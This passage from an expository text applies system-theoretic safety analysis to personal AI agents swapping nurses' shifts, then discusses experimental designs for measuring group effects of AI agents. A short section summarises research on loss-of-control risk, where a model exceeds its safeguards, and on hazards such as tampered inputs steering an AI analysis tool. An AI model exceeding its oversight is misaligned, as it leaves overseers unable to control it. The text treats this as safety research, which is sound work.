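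The setup around a model can matter more than the model itself. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on finding and operating published scientific models. It varied the information the agents received, their reasoning, their instructions to check their work, their time limit and the size of the language model they ran on. Information had the largest effect. A hospital should therefore record what information each agent has, including how old its copy of the rota is, as well as which model it runs on.

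The swaps also affect patients and any nurses without agents, who have delegated nothing. Zhu and Cai distinguish such people from the delegator because those affected need their own ways to learn what is happening, object to it and have harm put right. An analysis that listed only "users" would leave them out.

The boundary also depends on who can change what. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) advises engineers to include the parts that the system's designers can at least partly control. A hospital cannot control when a patient's heart stops, but it can decide who is on duty. A company that analysed only its own agent would probably leave out the rota software and miss the harm described below.

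### The four steps of STPA

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) grew out of the work of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Many older methods look for parts that might fail, but STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as designed. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a car-rental company in Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. The device disabled cars while they were on ferries, and the ferries were stuck until enough tow trucks arrived.

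The first step is to name the losses. A loss is harm to anything that the people with a stake in the system consider unacceptable to lose. On the ward, the losses could be injury to a patient, damage to a nurse's health, and nurses leaving because they feel badly treated.

The team then lists the hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. The ward has four:

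- a shift has no senior nurse, meaning one trained to lead a resuscitation
- a shift has fewer than six nurses
- a nurse works without enough rest
- unpopular shifts fall mainly on nurses who find it hard to refuse

"An agent misreads the rota" does not belong on this list. It is one possible cause of a hazard, and starting from causes makes it easy to overlook others. Reversing each hazard gives a constraint, such as "every shift must have a senior nurse".

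The second step is to draw who controls and informs whom. A controller is a person or program that makes decisions to steer something else. Its decisions are control actions, and the information it gets back is feedback. The result is called a control structure, and the ward's would look like this:

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Ward manager | Publishes the rota, cancels swaps | A weekly list of completed swaps |
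| Nurse | Tells her agent which shifts to avoid, accepts or refuses offers | Her agent's reports |
| Agent | Offers, holds and confirms swaps | A copy of the rota, refreshed every hour |
| Rota software | Accepts or rejects swaps | The number of nurses on each shift |

The table already shows a weakness. The rota software can block a swap at once but does not check seniority. The manager cares about seniority but sees only a list of separate swaps, each of which may look harmless.

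The third step is to find unsafe control actions, which are actions that would lead to a hazard in a particular context. Confirming a swap is usually harmless, so the context has to be part of the description. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways in which an action can be unsafe:

| How the action is unsafe | Example on the ward |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | The manager does not cancel a swap that has left a shift without a senior nurse |
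| Somebody takes it | An agent confirms a swap that removes the last senior nurse from a shift |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | An agent confirms a swap before the nurse taking the shift has had time to rest |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | An agent keeps a shift on hold for a better offer while the ward needs someone to fill it |

The fourth step is to trace how each unsafe action could come about, in an account called a loss scenario. Many scenarios involve the controller's process model, its picture of the current situation. This model can be wrong because feedback is late, missing or misread, and the controller may then make a reasonable decision that does harm.

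Suppose A and B are the only senior nurses due to work on Saturday night. Each would like the night off and has told their agent to arrange it only if another senior nurse stays on. Junior nurses C and D are willing to swap.

| Time | Event | Seniors on the shift | Seniors in the agents' copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | The copy refreshes | A and B | A and B |
| 12:10 | A's agent swaps her with C | B | A and B |
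| 12:20 | B's agent swaps her with D | None | A and B |
| 13:00 | The copy refreshes | None | None |

Nobody on duty that Saturday night can lead a resuscitation, even though both agents did what their owners asked and checked the rule first. The rota software accepted both swaps because the shift still had six nurses. Testing either agent alone would not have revealed the problem.

To enforce the constraint, the rota software should check seniority when it accepts a swap. It would then have refused B's swap at 12:20. Giving the agents a live copy of the rota would help less, because two agents could still check it within the same few seconds. The team should also add a constraint that if a shift still has no senior nurse, the manager must find out in time to call one in.

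An analyst using STPA also looks for ways a safe action could fail to take effect. For example, the manager might cancel B's swap after B has stopped checking her messages, so B still stays at home.

### Changing the agents' number, position and visibility

The analysis so far assumes that every nurse has an agent. Suppose instead that neither A nor B has one, and each arranges a swap at a random moment in the two weeks after the manager publishes the rota, using the same hourly copy. Two weeks contain 336 hours, so the chance that both swaps fall within the same hour is 1 in 336, or 0.3 per cent. The chance is no higher if only A has an agent, because B's swap still comes at a random time. But if both have agents that start trading as soon as the rota appears, both swaps will probably fall within the first hour.

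The number of swaps also affects how well safeguards work. The hospital might ask the manager to approve every swap. At five minutes each, 12 swaps a week would take her an hour. If agents make swapping so easy that there are 120 a week, she would need ten hours and might start approving them without looking.

To change the agents' position, the hospital could replace the 28 personal agents with one shared agent that handles all swaps one at a time. It would already have A's swap on record when it assessed B's, which would remove the Saturday problem. Leveson and Thomas describe a similar arrangement in aviation. If every airline chose its own schedule, too many aircraft might try to land at the same airport at 5 pm, so air traffic control coordinates them, even though some flights then take a longer route.

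But a shared agent needs its own list of unsafe actions, because it has to choose between nurses who want the same night off, which no personal agent had to do. An error in its rules would also affect the whole ward, and if it went offline, nobody could swap shifts through it. Leveson and Thomas describe the general trade-off. Controllers working side by side can act quickly and independently, but may make wrong assumptions about one another. A chain of command makes responsibilities clearer, but can slow the response and depends more on each link.

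Visibility changes what people believe. If C thinks that A herself wrote the message asking for Saturday, C may agree as a favour and expect one in return. A may not know that C has done her a favour. C may also assume that A has spoken to the manager. A label saying that an agent sent the message would correct these beliefs but, given the machine penalty, might make C more likely to refuse. It would not prevent the Saturday problem, because it would not give anyone a more recent rota.

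### What evidence each concern needs

STPA lists ways harm could happen, but does not show how often each one occurs. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) organises the evidence by dividing evaluation into three layers, each of which takes in more of the setting. The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical parts, the human interaction layer covers what happens when people use it, and the systemic impact layer covers its effects on institutions, society, the economy and the environment. A team can assess all three at the same time.

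| Layer | Question on the ward | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Does the agent read rotas correctly and respect its owner's limits? | Tests on sample rotas |
| Human interaction | Do nurses notice when an agent has arranged a bad swap? | Trials with nurses using the agent |
| Systemic impact | Who works the nights after six months, and who has left? | Staffing records and interviews |

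Analysing the systemic layer can reveal harm that no single decision would show. The ward has 42 night shifts to fill each week, or 1.5 per nurse. Suppose 20 nurses have agents and eight do not. The agents send many polite requests, and each of the eight agrees to take one extra night a week in exchange for a day shift. Those eight then work 2.5 nights a week, while the other 20 work 1.1. Because everyone consented to every swap, the harm is visible only when someone adds up the nights.

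Weidinger and colleagues also reviewed the evaluations of generative AI they could find up to October 2023. Most tested capabilities, and few tested human interaction or systemic impact. The review is three years old and may not be complete, so it is poor evidence of current practice. The scheme is still useful because it keeps a team from assuming that success at one layer answers a question about another.

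### What the analysis may have left out

A team can follow every step and still define the problem badly. Selbst, boyd and colleagues examined this problem in fair machine learning research in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019). Programmers routinely use abstraction, which means describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring what surrounds it. Selbst and colleagues argue that this leads to errors when the goal is social, because fairness is a property of a court or an employer, not of the software it uses. They describe five "traps", three of which apply directly to the ward.

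In the framing trap, the analysis leaves out part of the system that determines the outcome. The paper's example is software that scores defendants' risk to help judges decide whom to release before trial. Suppose it recommends release for 60 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups. If judges follow all of these recommendations for the first group but reject a quarter of them for the second, they release 60 defendants from the first and 45 from the second, so the court treats the groups unequally even though the software treats them equally. On the ward, a supplier could truthfully say that its agent always checks for a senior nurse, but that claim wouldn't cover the other agents.

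The portability trap is to assume that what works in one setting will work in another. Hospitals could define "senior" differently, and an intensive care unit might need four senior nurses where a general ward needs one. The team has to repeat at least the first two steps of STPA for each new setting, even if the agent is the same.

The formalism trap is treating a mathematical definition as the full meaning of a social idea. For example, the hospital could define a fair rota as one in which everybody works the same number of nights. But some nurses prefer nights, and others have small children. It also matters whether a nurse chose to work a night or gave in after the tenth request. People may reasonably disagree about what is fair, and may change their minds.

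This exposes a limit of STPA, which works best when everyone can agree whether a hazard is present. Anyone can check whether a shift has a senior nurse, but agreeing on which nurses "find it hard to refuse" takes continuing discussion, which the hospital would have to provide. Selbst and colleagues make a conceptual argument, so it shows what an analysis can miss but not how often analysts miss it.

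### Recent uses

Safety researchers have begun to apply STPA to advanced AI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives constraints for a case in which a model exceeds what its safeguards were designed to handle. Oversight must match the model's capabilities and independence, and the system must detect any mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. This mismatch could arise on the ward if a supplier's update let agents negotiate multi-way swaps overnight when the hospital had planned only for swaps between two people.

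*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies the method to an AI tool that itself helps engineers carry out STPA. The controllers include the language model, the software that checks its output and the engineer on call. The hazards it identifies include an unlogged call to the model, a report emailed with unresolved errors, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. These are mostly flaws in the harness, which supports Zhu and Cai's case for including the harness in the analysis.

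*System Safety for Health Information Technology*, a 2025 MIT report and the closest real counterpart to the ward, applied STPA to the systems that support clinical decisions at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. It found seven recurring weaknesses, including delayed or unused feedback, competing priorities and unclear ownership of clinical rules. An earlier study of laboratory data by the same group drew on interviews with 50 people from agencies, laboratories, healthcare and industry, and identified hundreds of unsafe actions and possible causes.

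All these projects identified hazards or produced constraints or recommendations, but these results don't show that fewer people came to harm. Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA has found more causes than older methods in every comparison, and at much lower cost. They helped create the method, so the claim needs independent support. Experts from aviation authorities and NASA who tried it reported both benefits and limitations in 2024, but Thomas also co-authored that review.

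The claim about cost is also disputed. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes STPA as labour-intensive and identifies its cost as the main obstacle to wider use. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes using language models for the repetitive parts. That could save time, but a team would still have to check for missing scenarios, which is difficult even for people. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal procedure, partly because newcomers get stuck on the last step and reviewers need a way to find gaps.

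### Can anyone foresee the consequences?

Some effects depend on habits that nobody has formed yet. Weidinger and colleagues discuss this as Collingridge's dilemma. A technology is easy to change early in its life, when its effects are hard to predict, and harder to change later, when they are easier to understand. Before the agents are in use, the hospital can easily require a seniority check, but it can only guess whether nurses will stop doing each other favours.

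STPA avoids part of the problem because it does not require a forecast. To justify a cheap check, the team needs to know only that two agents could remove both senior nurses, not how likely this is. STPA is less helpful when a safeguard is expensive, because the hospital then has to know how large the risk is.

Teams usually handle effects they cannot foresee by deploying in stages, starting small and expanding only if the results are acceptable. On the ward, the agents could spend a month listing the swaps they would make without making them. The manager could then check whether those swaps would leave any shift without a senior nurse, before any patient is at risk. The agents could then make real swaps on one ward, once the team has agreed on limits that would end the trial if crossed.

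How the hospital chooses participants affects what it can learn. If a random tenth of its nurses volunteer, the chance that both senior nurses on a given shift have agents is about 1 in 100. The trial could look safe because it rarely creates the dangerous situation. Giving agents to everyone on a single ward does create it, although that ward may not be typical. Even a good trial can miss slow effects, so the hospital has to keep monitoring after deployment and be able to switch the agents off.

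### Whom should the team ask?

The results of STPA depend on which losses the team lists in the first step. Leveson and Thomas write that management, regulators or customers may define these losses. A team that asked only managers might list patient injuries and overtime costs but never consider who works the night shifts. Weidinger and colleagues accept that evaluation always involves judgements about what matters. They recommend documenting those judgements and making the important ones with the people affected.

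On the ward, the team would consult nurses with and without agents, patients, and staff who work only at night. STPA makes their contributions easier to use because the team links every unsafe action to a hazard and every hazard to a loss. If the analysis doesn't list unfairly assigned night shifts as a loss, a nurse can point this out, and the team can see which parts to redo.

Participation takes time from people who may have little to spare, and Weidinger and colleagues warn that measuring effects on a group can expose its members to surveillance. A vote would not protect the eight nurses with extra nights or the quickest nurse, so they need a right to object even if they are outvoted. The objection to the list therefore remains partly valid, because no choice of participants makes it neutral, but writing the list down lets people see whose concerns it includes.

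### Who is responsible for the setting?

A company that develops a language model may never hear of the ward. It cannot test the model with every hospital's rota and has no authority over staffing. It would be unreasonable to hold it solely responsible for what happened on Saturday night.

Weidinger and colleagues propose sharing the work according to who is best placed to do it. Model developers have the main responsibility for testing capabilities, and companies that build applications for studying how people use them. Governments and other outside bodies are often best placed to examine systemic effects. On the ward, the duties could be divided like this:

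| Party | Duty |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Test the model, publish its known limits and announce changes |
| Supplier of the agent | Test it with nurses and keep a record of every swap |
| Supplier of the rota software | Check each swap against current staffing rules |
| Hospital | Set the rules, run the trial and monitor who works which shifts |
| Regulator | Compare hospitals and investigate serious incidents |

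The company best placed to prevent the Saturday problem is the one that makes the rota software, and it may not have built any AI. If nurses bring their own agents, the hospital may have no contract with the suppliers, but it can still control what those agents do by accepting swaps only through software that enforces its rules.

Shared duties can fail if each party assumes that another has acted. The supplier might believe that the hospital checks seniority while the hospital believes that the agent does. The hospital can prevent this by naming one party responsible for each constraint. Developers also have to tell hospitals what they tested, and hospitals have to report back what went wrong.

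### What model-level testing does better

Some flaws, such as a tendency to give out harmful biological information, are dangerous in almost any setting. It makes more sense for the developer to find these once than for every hospital to look for them. Developers can also test the model before anyone is exposed to it, and use the results to compare versions and correct faults.

Automated tests are also much better at finding rare errors. Suppose an agent misreads the rota once in 2,000 swaps. With 120 swaps a week, the ward would see one such error about every four months and might not recognise it. An automated test with 100,000 sample swaps would produce about 50, enough to look for a pattern.

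Repeated testing matters because agents are inconsistent. In the experiment by Wiedmann and colleagues, about 54 per cent of the variation in scores among genuine attempts came from differences between runs of the same configuration. One successful demonstration is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will perform. The researchers collected more than 18,000 runs under controlled conditions, but a ward can't repeat a situation this way, because it has only one Saturday night a week and each one is different.

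Controlled tests can also show which safeguards work. Wiedmann and colleagues found that telling agents to verify their answers had little effect on whether they did, but giving them a dedicated verification tool changed their behaviour substantially. The tasks were scientific and the models all came from one family, so the result may not carry over to shift swaps. It still gives the hospital a reason not to rely on an instruction to double-check the rota. Even an agent that followed that instruction at 12:20 would have found A on duty in its copy.

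## How to measure effects on groups

To find out whether an AI agent helps people, a hospital might give it to half of them at random and compare the two halves, which is the usual way to test a medicine or a product. The result can be wrong when the people being compared affect one another, as they do when they share a ward, a market or a microscope.

### Why an ordinary comparison can mislead

Suppose 200 people want an appointment at a clinic that has only 100. The clinic picks half of the people at random and gives each a booking agent. The agents are quick, so their users get 75 of the appointments and the other 100 people get 25. Comparing the two groups shows a gain of 50 percentage points. But if the clinic gives everyone an agent, there are still only 100 appointments, so half of the 200 people get one, the same as when no one had an agent.

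The randomisation worked, but the people without agents did badly because agent users took appointments that would otherwise have gone to them. This is interference, which occurs when one person's outcome depends on whether other people received the treatment. *Network experiment designs for inferring causal effects under interference* discusses the problem for social networks, where a company might test a new way of ranking the news feed on a random sample of users. What those users see can affect what they share with users outside the sample.

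Interference can also hide a benefit. If a navigation agent eases traffic for all drivers equally, comparing those who use it with those who don't will show no effect, even though everyone arrives earlier.

### Direct, spillover and total effects

Y(1, p) is the average outcome for people who have an agent in a group where a share p of members have one. Y(0, p) is the average for people without an agent in the same group, and Y(0, 0) is the average in a group with no agents. Vaccine researchers needed definitions of this kind because a vaccine can protect people who never receive it. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* (Jia, Boyer and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard ones. The table adapts them to count gains instead of harms prevented.

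| Effect | Formula | Appointments, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Y(1, p) − Y(0, p) | 75 − 25 = 50 points |
| Spillover on non-users | Y(0, p) − Y(0, 0) | 25 − 50 = −25 points |
| Total, for a user | Y(1, p) − Y(0, 0) | 75 − 50 = 25 points |
| Overall, for the whole group | p × total + (1 − p) × spillover | 0.5 × 25 − 0.5 × 25 = 0 |

The total effect is the sum of the direct and spillover effects. An ordinary comparison measures only the direct effect, but a clinic deciding whether to adopt the agents for everyone needs to know the overall effect. The names vary between fields, so it helps to check the formula. For example, *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (Baird, Bohren and colleagues, 2017) uses "total causal effect" for the average over everyone in a treated group, which is the last row of the table.

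Researchers who can observe only one group sometimes multiply the direct effect by the number of people treated and call the result a minimum estimate of the benefit. Jia and colleagues found this calculation in studies of deaths prevented by COVID-19 vaccines, and warn against it unless the direction of the spillovers is known. At the clinic, multiplying a direct effect of 50 percentage points by 100 users would give 50 extra appointments, but there were no extra appointments.

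The effects also change with the share of users. Suppose a user is always three times as likely as a non-user to get an appointment:

| Share with an agent | Users who succeed | Non-users who succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 50% |
| 25% | 100% | 33% |
| 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 75% | 60% | 20% |
| 100% | 50% | – |

The first users do very well, but their advantage over the original 50 per cent shrinks as more people use agents. At every stage, a non-user would still do better with an agent. If each agent costs a little money, the result is a social dilemma in which everyone pays for an agent and nobody ends up better off. Researchers could not see this pattern in a trial that tested only one proportion of users.

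### Randomising whole groups

The simplest remedy is to randomise clinics instead of patients. If ten clinics give agents to everyone and ten give them to nobody, half of the patients in each set succeed, and the comparison correctly shows no overall effect.

This works only if patients of different clinics don't affect one another. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* calls this assumption partial interference, meaning that effects can spread within a group but not between groups. It would fail if people who couldn't get an appointment at a clinic with agents then tried a clinic without agents. They would lower the success rate at the second clinic and make the agents look better than they are.

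Randomising groups also reduces precision, because members of a group tend to resemble one another. Suppose a company has 40 teams of ten people and wants to know whether an assistant changes how often colleagues help each other. Some teams are friendlier than others, so ten answers from one team give less information than one answer from each of ten teams. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in an outcome that lies between groups. A sample of N people in groups of n gives about as much precision as N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent people. If ρ is 0.2, the 400 employees give about as much precision as 400 / 2.8, or about 143, independent people.

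Doubling the size of each team would raise this only to 167, while doubling the number of teams would raise it to 286. A company that wants to measure effects on groups therefore needs many groups, and having many people in a few groups is a poor substitute.

### Varying the share who have an agent

Comparing groups in which everyone has an agent with groups in which nobody does gives the overall effect of full adoption, but it can't separate direct effects from spillovers because no group contains both users and non-users. Researchers can separate them with a two-stage experiment. They first randomly assign each group the share of its members who will receive the agent, such as none, half or three-quarters, and then randomly pick those members.

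Baird and colleagues call this a randomised saturation design. People without an agent are either "pure controls", in groups where nobody has one, or "within-cluster controls", in groups where others do. The difference in outcomes between these two kinds of controls is the spillover. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* reports such a trial in Honduras, in which researchers assigned each village a dosage and then chose which households would receive the programme.

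Testing several shares of users gives more information but makes each comparison less precise. Suppose the company compares 20 teams in which everyone has the assistant with 20 in which nobody does. If it instead sets the share of users at 0, 20, 50 and 80 per cent, with ten teams at each, comparing any one share with zero uses only 20 teams. The margin of error on the team average becomes 1.41 times as wide, and the company would need 80 teams in total to make it as narrow as before. Estimates for users alone are even less precise at the 20 per cent share, where each team has only two users.

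Baird and colleagues show that this trade-off is unavoidable. Varying the shares lets researchers see how the effects change, but makes the average effect harder to detect. The best design therefore depends on which effects matter most. A post on the World Bank's development blog explains that finding the right division of people into users, within-cluster controls and pure controls is more complicated than splitting them equally, and introduces software for calculating it. Cai (2022) proves in *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* that, when there is no interference and researchers compare simple averages, the best design in this family is always to randomise either individuals or whole groups. With interference, another design in the family may be best.

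Researchers also have to count people outside the study when they calculate what share of a group received a programme. Baird and colleagues mention an experiment that sampled every fourth household in a neighbourhood and offered the programme to 80 per cent of those sampled, so only 20 per cent of the neighbourhood received the offer. A company that studied ten volunteers in an office of 40 could overstate the share in the same way if it left out the other 30 people.

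### Recording exposure through ties

Many networks don't divide into separate groups. A researcher may work with two people in her laboratory and three elsewhere, each of whom has other collaborators. *Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of HIV/AIDS Prevention* points out that a two-stage design may be impossible when effects pass between neighbours, because one person can have many neighbours and so belong to many overlapping sets.

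Alternatively, researchers can map the ties first, assign agents at random and calculate each person's exposure. If two of someone's four collaborators receive an agent, her exposure is 50 per cent. Researchers can then compare people with the same treatment but different exposure.

Even when agents are assigned at random, people with more collaborators are more likely to be exposed to one through a collaborator. If everyone has a 50 per cent chance of receiving an agent, the chance that at least one collaborator has one is 50 per cent for a person with one collaborator and 94 per cent for a person with four. Comparing exposed with unexposed people would therefore largely compare popular people with isolated ones. Because the researchers know how they assigned the agents, they can calculate how much exposure each person would receive on average and adjust for it. *Robust Signal Maximization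 in Spillover Experiments* (2026) uses this kind of adjustment and shows how to choose assignments that make the estimates as precise as possible.

The definition of exposure also has to match how the effect spreads. In the colour game, deadlocks became shorter even between people who had no tie to a bot. A measure that counted only direct ties would have classed those people as unexposed and underestimated the benefit. Recording ties before the agents arrive also matters, because the agents may change them. Otherwise, someone who stops consulting a colleague after getting an assistant would seem never to have been exposed to that colleague.

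### A design that separates the factors

These methods deal with interference but don't show why a group changed. An agent's position, the number of agents and what people know about the agents can all affect the group at once. To separate these effects, researchers have to vary each factor while keeping the others the same.

Suppose researchers form groups of 20 to solve a problem together. They test eight kinds of mixed group, which vary in whether three or ten members are agents, whether the agents occupy the best-connected or the least-connected nodes, and whether they are labelled as agents. The researchers also form groups made up only of agents and two kinds of all-human group. In one kind, people know that everyone is human. In the other, they receive the same warning as people in the unlabelled mixed groups, that some sessions of the study include agents.

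| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| All-human groups with and without the warning | Suspicion that an agent may be present |
| Warned all-human groups and unlabelled mixed groups | What the agents do |
| Unlabelled and labelled mixed groups | Knowing which members are agents |
| Agents on the best- and least-connected nodes | Position |
| Three agents and ten agents | Number |
| Mixed groups and all-agent groups | What the people contribute |

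With 20 groups in each of the 11 conditions, the experiment needs 220 groups and 2,960 people, fewer than the 4,000 who took part in the colour game. The design uses participants efficiently because every mixed group contributes to several comparisons. The test of labels, for example, compares 80 groups with 80 others. Researchers can also test whether one factor changes the effect of another, such as whether a label matters more when the agent is a hub.

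In this design, agents replace people, so the groups stay the same size. An experiment that added three agents to a full group would mix up the effect of agents with that of a larger group. Hemmatian and colleagues report that in human groups the gains from extra members diminish and can reverse.

They also divide group tasks into five types: competition, coordination, cooperation, the spread of information or behaviour, and collective decisions. A finding about one type may not hold for another, so the researchers would need to repeat the main comparisons with at least a coordination game and a social dilemma before drawing conclusions about groups in general.

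### Software for live group experiments

Until recently, researchers who wanted to run such an experiment usually had to build their own software, because survey platforms handle one person at a time and the older tools for group games require programming. *Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) presents a free platform, developed mostly at Google, that lets researchers bring people and language-model agents together in the same live session without writing any code.

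An experimenter assembles a study from stages such as a survey, a group chat or an election. Agents can join as ordinary participants or as mediators who guide a discussion. The platform can delay their messages, since an instant reply could reveal a covert agent. It can also give everyone a neutral name such as "Anonymous Owl", so that names don't reveal who is human.

Much of the platform is meant to help keep a group together. People first enter a lobby, where the experimenter can sort them into groups, for example by putting people with opposing views together. If someone stops responding, the experimenter can check on them and replace them during the session. Dropouts are a serious problem in this research, as the bargaining experiment with AI labels showed. Replacing someone keeps the session going, but the newcomer has missed part of the group's history, so researchers should record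 when each replacement happened.

In a year of public use, 88 experimenters created 597 experiments with 9,195 participants. These figures show demand for the platform but don't measure the quality of the studies. The average was about 15 participants per experiment, fewer than a single group in the design above, so many of the experiments were probably drafts, tests or small pilots.

### Tracking opinions through a mixed network

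Gaubert and colleagues' study of opinions about red meat used another method, which doesn't require everyone to be online at once. The upper half of the five-by-five grid started with statements supporting the claim that red meat causes disease, and the lower half with statements against it. Each participant rewrote the nearby statement that the group seemed most likely to accept, then left, and a new participant took their position in the next round. A human-only network therefore needed 200 people for eight rounds.

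A language model then coded every statement as 1 (in favour), −1 (against) or 0 (neutral or presenting both sides). Polarisation is the variance of these codes, the average squared distance from their mean. A grid that starts with 14 statements in favour and 11 against scores 0.99, and a grid on which everyone agrees scores 0. A second measure is the correlation between each statement's code and the average code of its neighbours, which is high when neighbours hold similar opinions.

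| Network | Runs | Final polarisation | Final correlation with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 1 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Agents only | 21 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Half people, half agents | 1 | 0.20 | 0.61 |

Gaubert and colleagues suggest that the agents may have acted as mediators and helped people reach a consensus. But the mixed network may have scored low simply because statements against the claim disappeared from it, leaving only favourable and neutral ones. A network with only those two kinds of statement can't score above 0.25, even if nobody has moved towards a compromise. The score also doesn't show whether the group dropped a false belief or suppressed a reasonable objection.

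Because each person took part only once, the method shows how statements change as they pass from one participant to the next, but not whether anyone changed their mind. The wording of the task also affects the results. When the researchers told agents to give their own opinion instead of the group's likely view, final polarisation in the agent-only networks rose from 0.36 to 0.57. They did not test the second wording on people.

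Researchers could still get firm answers from this method by repeating it enough times. If human and mixed networks vary as much as the agent-only ones did, detecting a true difference of 0.25 with the usual 80 per cent probability would take about 23 networks of each kind. That would require 6,900 people, compared with the 300 in the study.

### What simulated people can and cannot replace

Given numbers like these, researchers may be tempted to use language models in place of people. Simulations let them try many designs cheaply, find confusing instructions and estimate how much results vary before paying participants. Researchers can also simulate conditions that would be wrong to impose on people, such as a group in which every agent lies.

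A simulated group may respond to the factor under study differently from a group of people. Han, Battu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* by giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 instructions adapted from an earlier experiment with people. The players sat in a ring and played a prisoner's dilemma with their two, four or six nearest neighbours. Cooperating gave the neighbours two, four or six times what the player gave up. In other games, players met random partners each round.

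The people cooperated more with fixed neighbours than with random partners, as one would expect if people return help and think they will meet the same partners again. They kept cooperating when the benefit-to-cost ratio was greater than the number of neighbours, the same condition as in Fu and colleagues' model. GPT-4 cooperated more with random partners than with fixed ones. GPT-3.5's cooperation rate stayed near 50 per cent in the larger games, whatever the ratio and the number of neighbours. A designer who relied on the GPT-4 simulation would have concluded that an organisation should keep reshuffling its teams, the opposite of what worked for people.

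Both models are now old, and Han and colleagues ran each setting only five times, on one kind of network. The result is therefore weak evidence of how current models would play. But it does show that a model can follow the rules of a game and make believable choices while getting the effect of the network backwards.

Predicting the result of a human experiment in advance, including the difference between its conditions, is a stricter test of a simulation than matching a human group's average. If the simulation gets several such differences right, researchers have some reason to trust it for similar groups and tasks, but they would have to repeat the test for each new model. Simulation gives stronger evidence when it uses the same agents as the real system. The crowding that Ezaki and colleagues found when AI agents received the same traffic warning is direct evidence about those agents, even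 though the roads were imaginary.

### Judges, altered environments and field studies

Simulations can also miss behaviour because the occasion for it never arises. If nobody in a simulated household breaks a promise, the log can't show how an agent reacts to a broken one. *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having a language model judge play a member of the household and provoke the situations the researchers want to test. For example, the judge might ask another character for a coffee to see whether the character follows through on the request.

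The researchers used 32 criteria, such as handling conflict and giving emotional support, in a life-simulation game with a family of five. The judge inside the game found enough evidence for a verdict 92 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for a model that only read the log and 54 per cent for one that could also search it. The difference was largest for conflict, where the figures were 100, 19 and 22 per cent.

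The verdicts of the judge in the game agreed with human ones 70 per cent of the time, compared with 33 and 40 per cent for the other two judges. Part of this gap arose because the scoring counted "insufficient evidence" as a wrong answer, although it may have been justified for a judge that could only read a log. The judge in the game recognised only 87 of the 144 failures that humans had identified. The game is a good way to produce difficult situations, but people should still check the verdicts.

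This kind of judge tests how an agent responds when provoked. It doesn't show how often the situation would arise or how real people would react, because everyone in the household is artificial.

Another approach keeps the task the same and changes one detail of the surroundings. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that a success score can hide important differences in behaviour. They imagine two customer-service agents with equally satisfied customers. One asks questions and solves the problem, while the other immediately offers a refund, which may encourage opportunistic complaints. Giving both agents easy and difficult complaints could reveal the difference, because the second agent would treat every complaint the same way.

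Cherep and colleagues also describe software that intercepts web pages and alters a product's price, rating or description before a shopping agent sees it. Any change in what the agent buys must then come from either the alteration or random variation between runs. The agents they tested were much more sensitive to such details than people were. This finding is about individual agents, but it suggests a risk for groups. If thousands of shoppers use the same agent, a small change to one page could send them all to the same seller. Testing that would require many agents buying from a limited stock.

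Only a field study can show what happens when people use a system in their own work, with their own colleagues and over a long period. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluation relies too much on tests done entirely by computer, and recommends combining field testing with red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Field testing shows how often the failures found by red teaming occur in ordinary use.

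Field studies are slow, and so much else changes in a workplace that the agent's effect can be hard to isolate. A hospital that introduced agents in January and found fewer favours between nurses in June might be seeing the effect of a staff shortage. Introducing the agents on randomly chosen wards first would solve much of this problem, provided there were enough wards. The approaches work best together. A judge in a simulation might reveal that an agent gives way to whoever complains most, a controlled change of environment could show what triggers this, and a field study could show whether quieter nurses end up with worse shifts.

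### How often anyone tests social effects

Developers publish little about the social effects of their models. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examines 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them independent. It covers seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. It scores each report from 0 for no mention of a topic to 3 for a detailed evaluation.

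Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and independent evaluations 2.64, partly because a developer's report scored 0 for every topic it left out, whereas the researchers found independent evaluations by searching for those topics. This difference in method does not explain the decline over time as easily. Reporting on environmental impact fell significantly after the third quarter of 2023, and Meta's reports went from evaluating bias in detail to mentioning it vaguely. One person at a for-profit developer told the researchers that such evaluations often happen only when they help sell the product, affect business results or satisfy a regulation.

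None of the seven topics covers what happens between people. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out effects on people and society, such as changes in trust or inequality, because these depend on where an organisation uses the model. Their review therefore can't show how often developers test for group effects, but developers who report so little about a model's own properties probably test little else.

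*Whose Good, Whose Place?* (Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles, 2026) comes closer to the question because it covers systems meant to affect communities. It reviews 112 papers from 2015 to 2026 on AI agents intended for social good, in areas such as disaster response, health and public administration.

| Main type of evaluation | Papers |
|---|---|
| Conceptual study | 36 |
| Simulation | 30 |
| Test on existing data | 12 |
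| User study | 11 |
| Field study | 5 |

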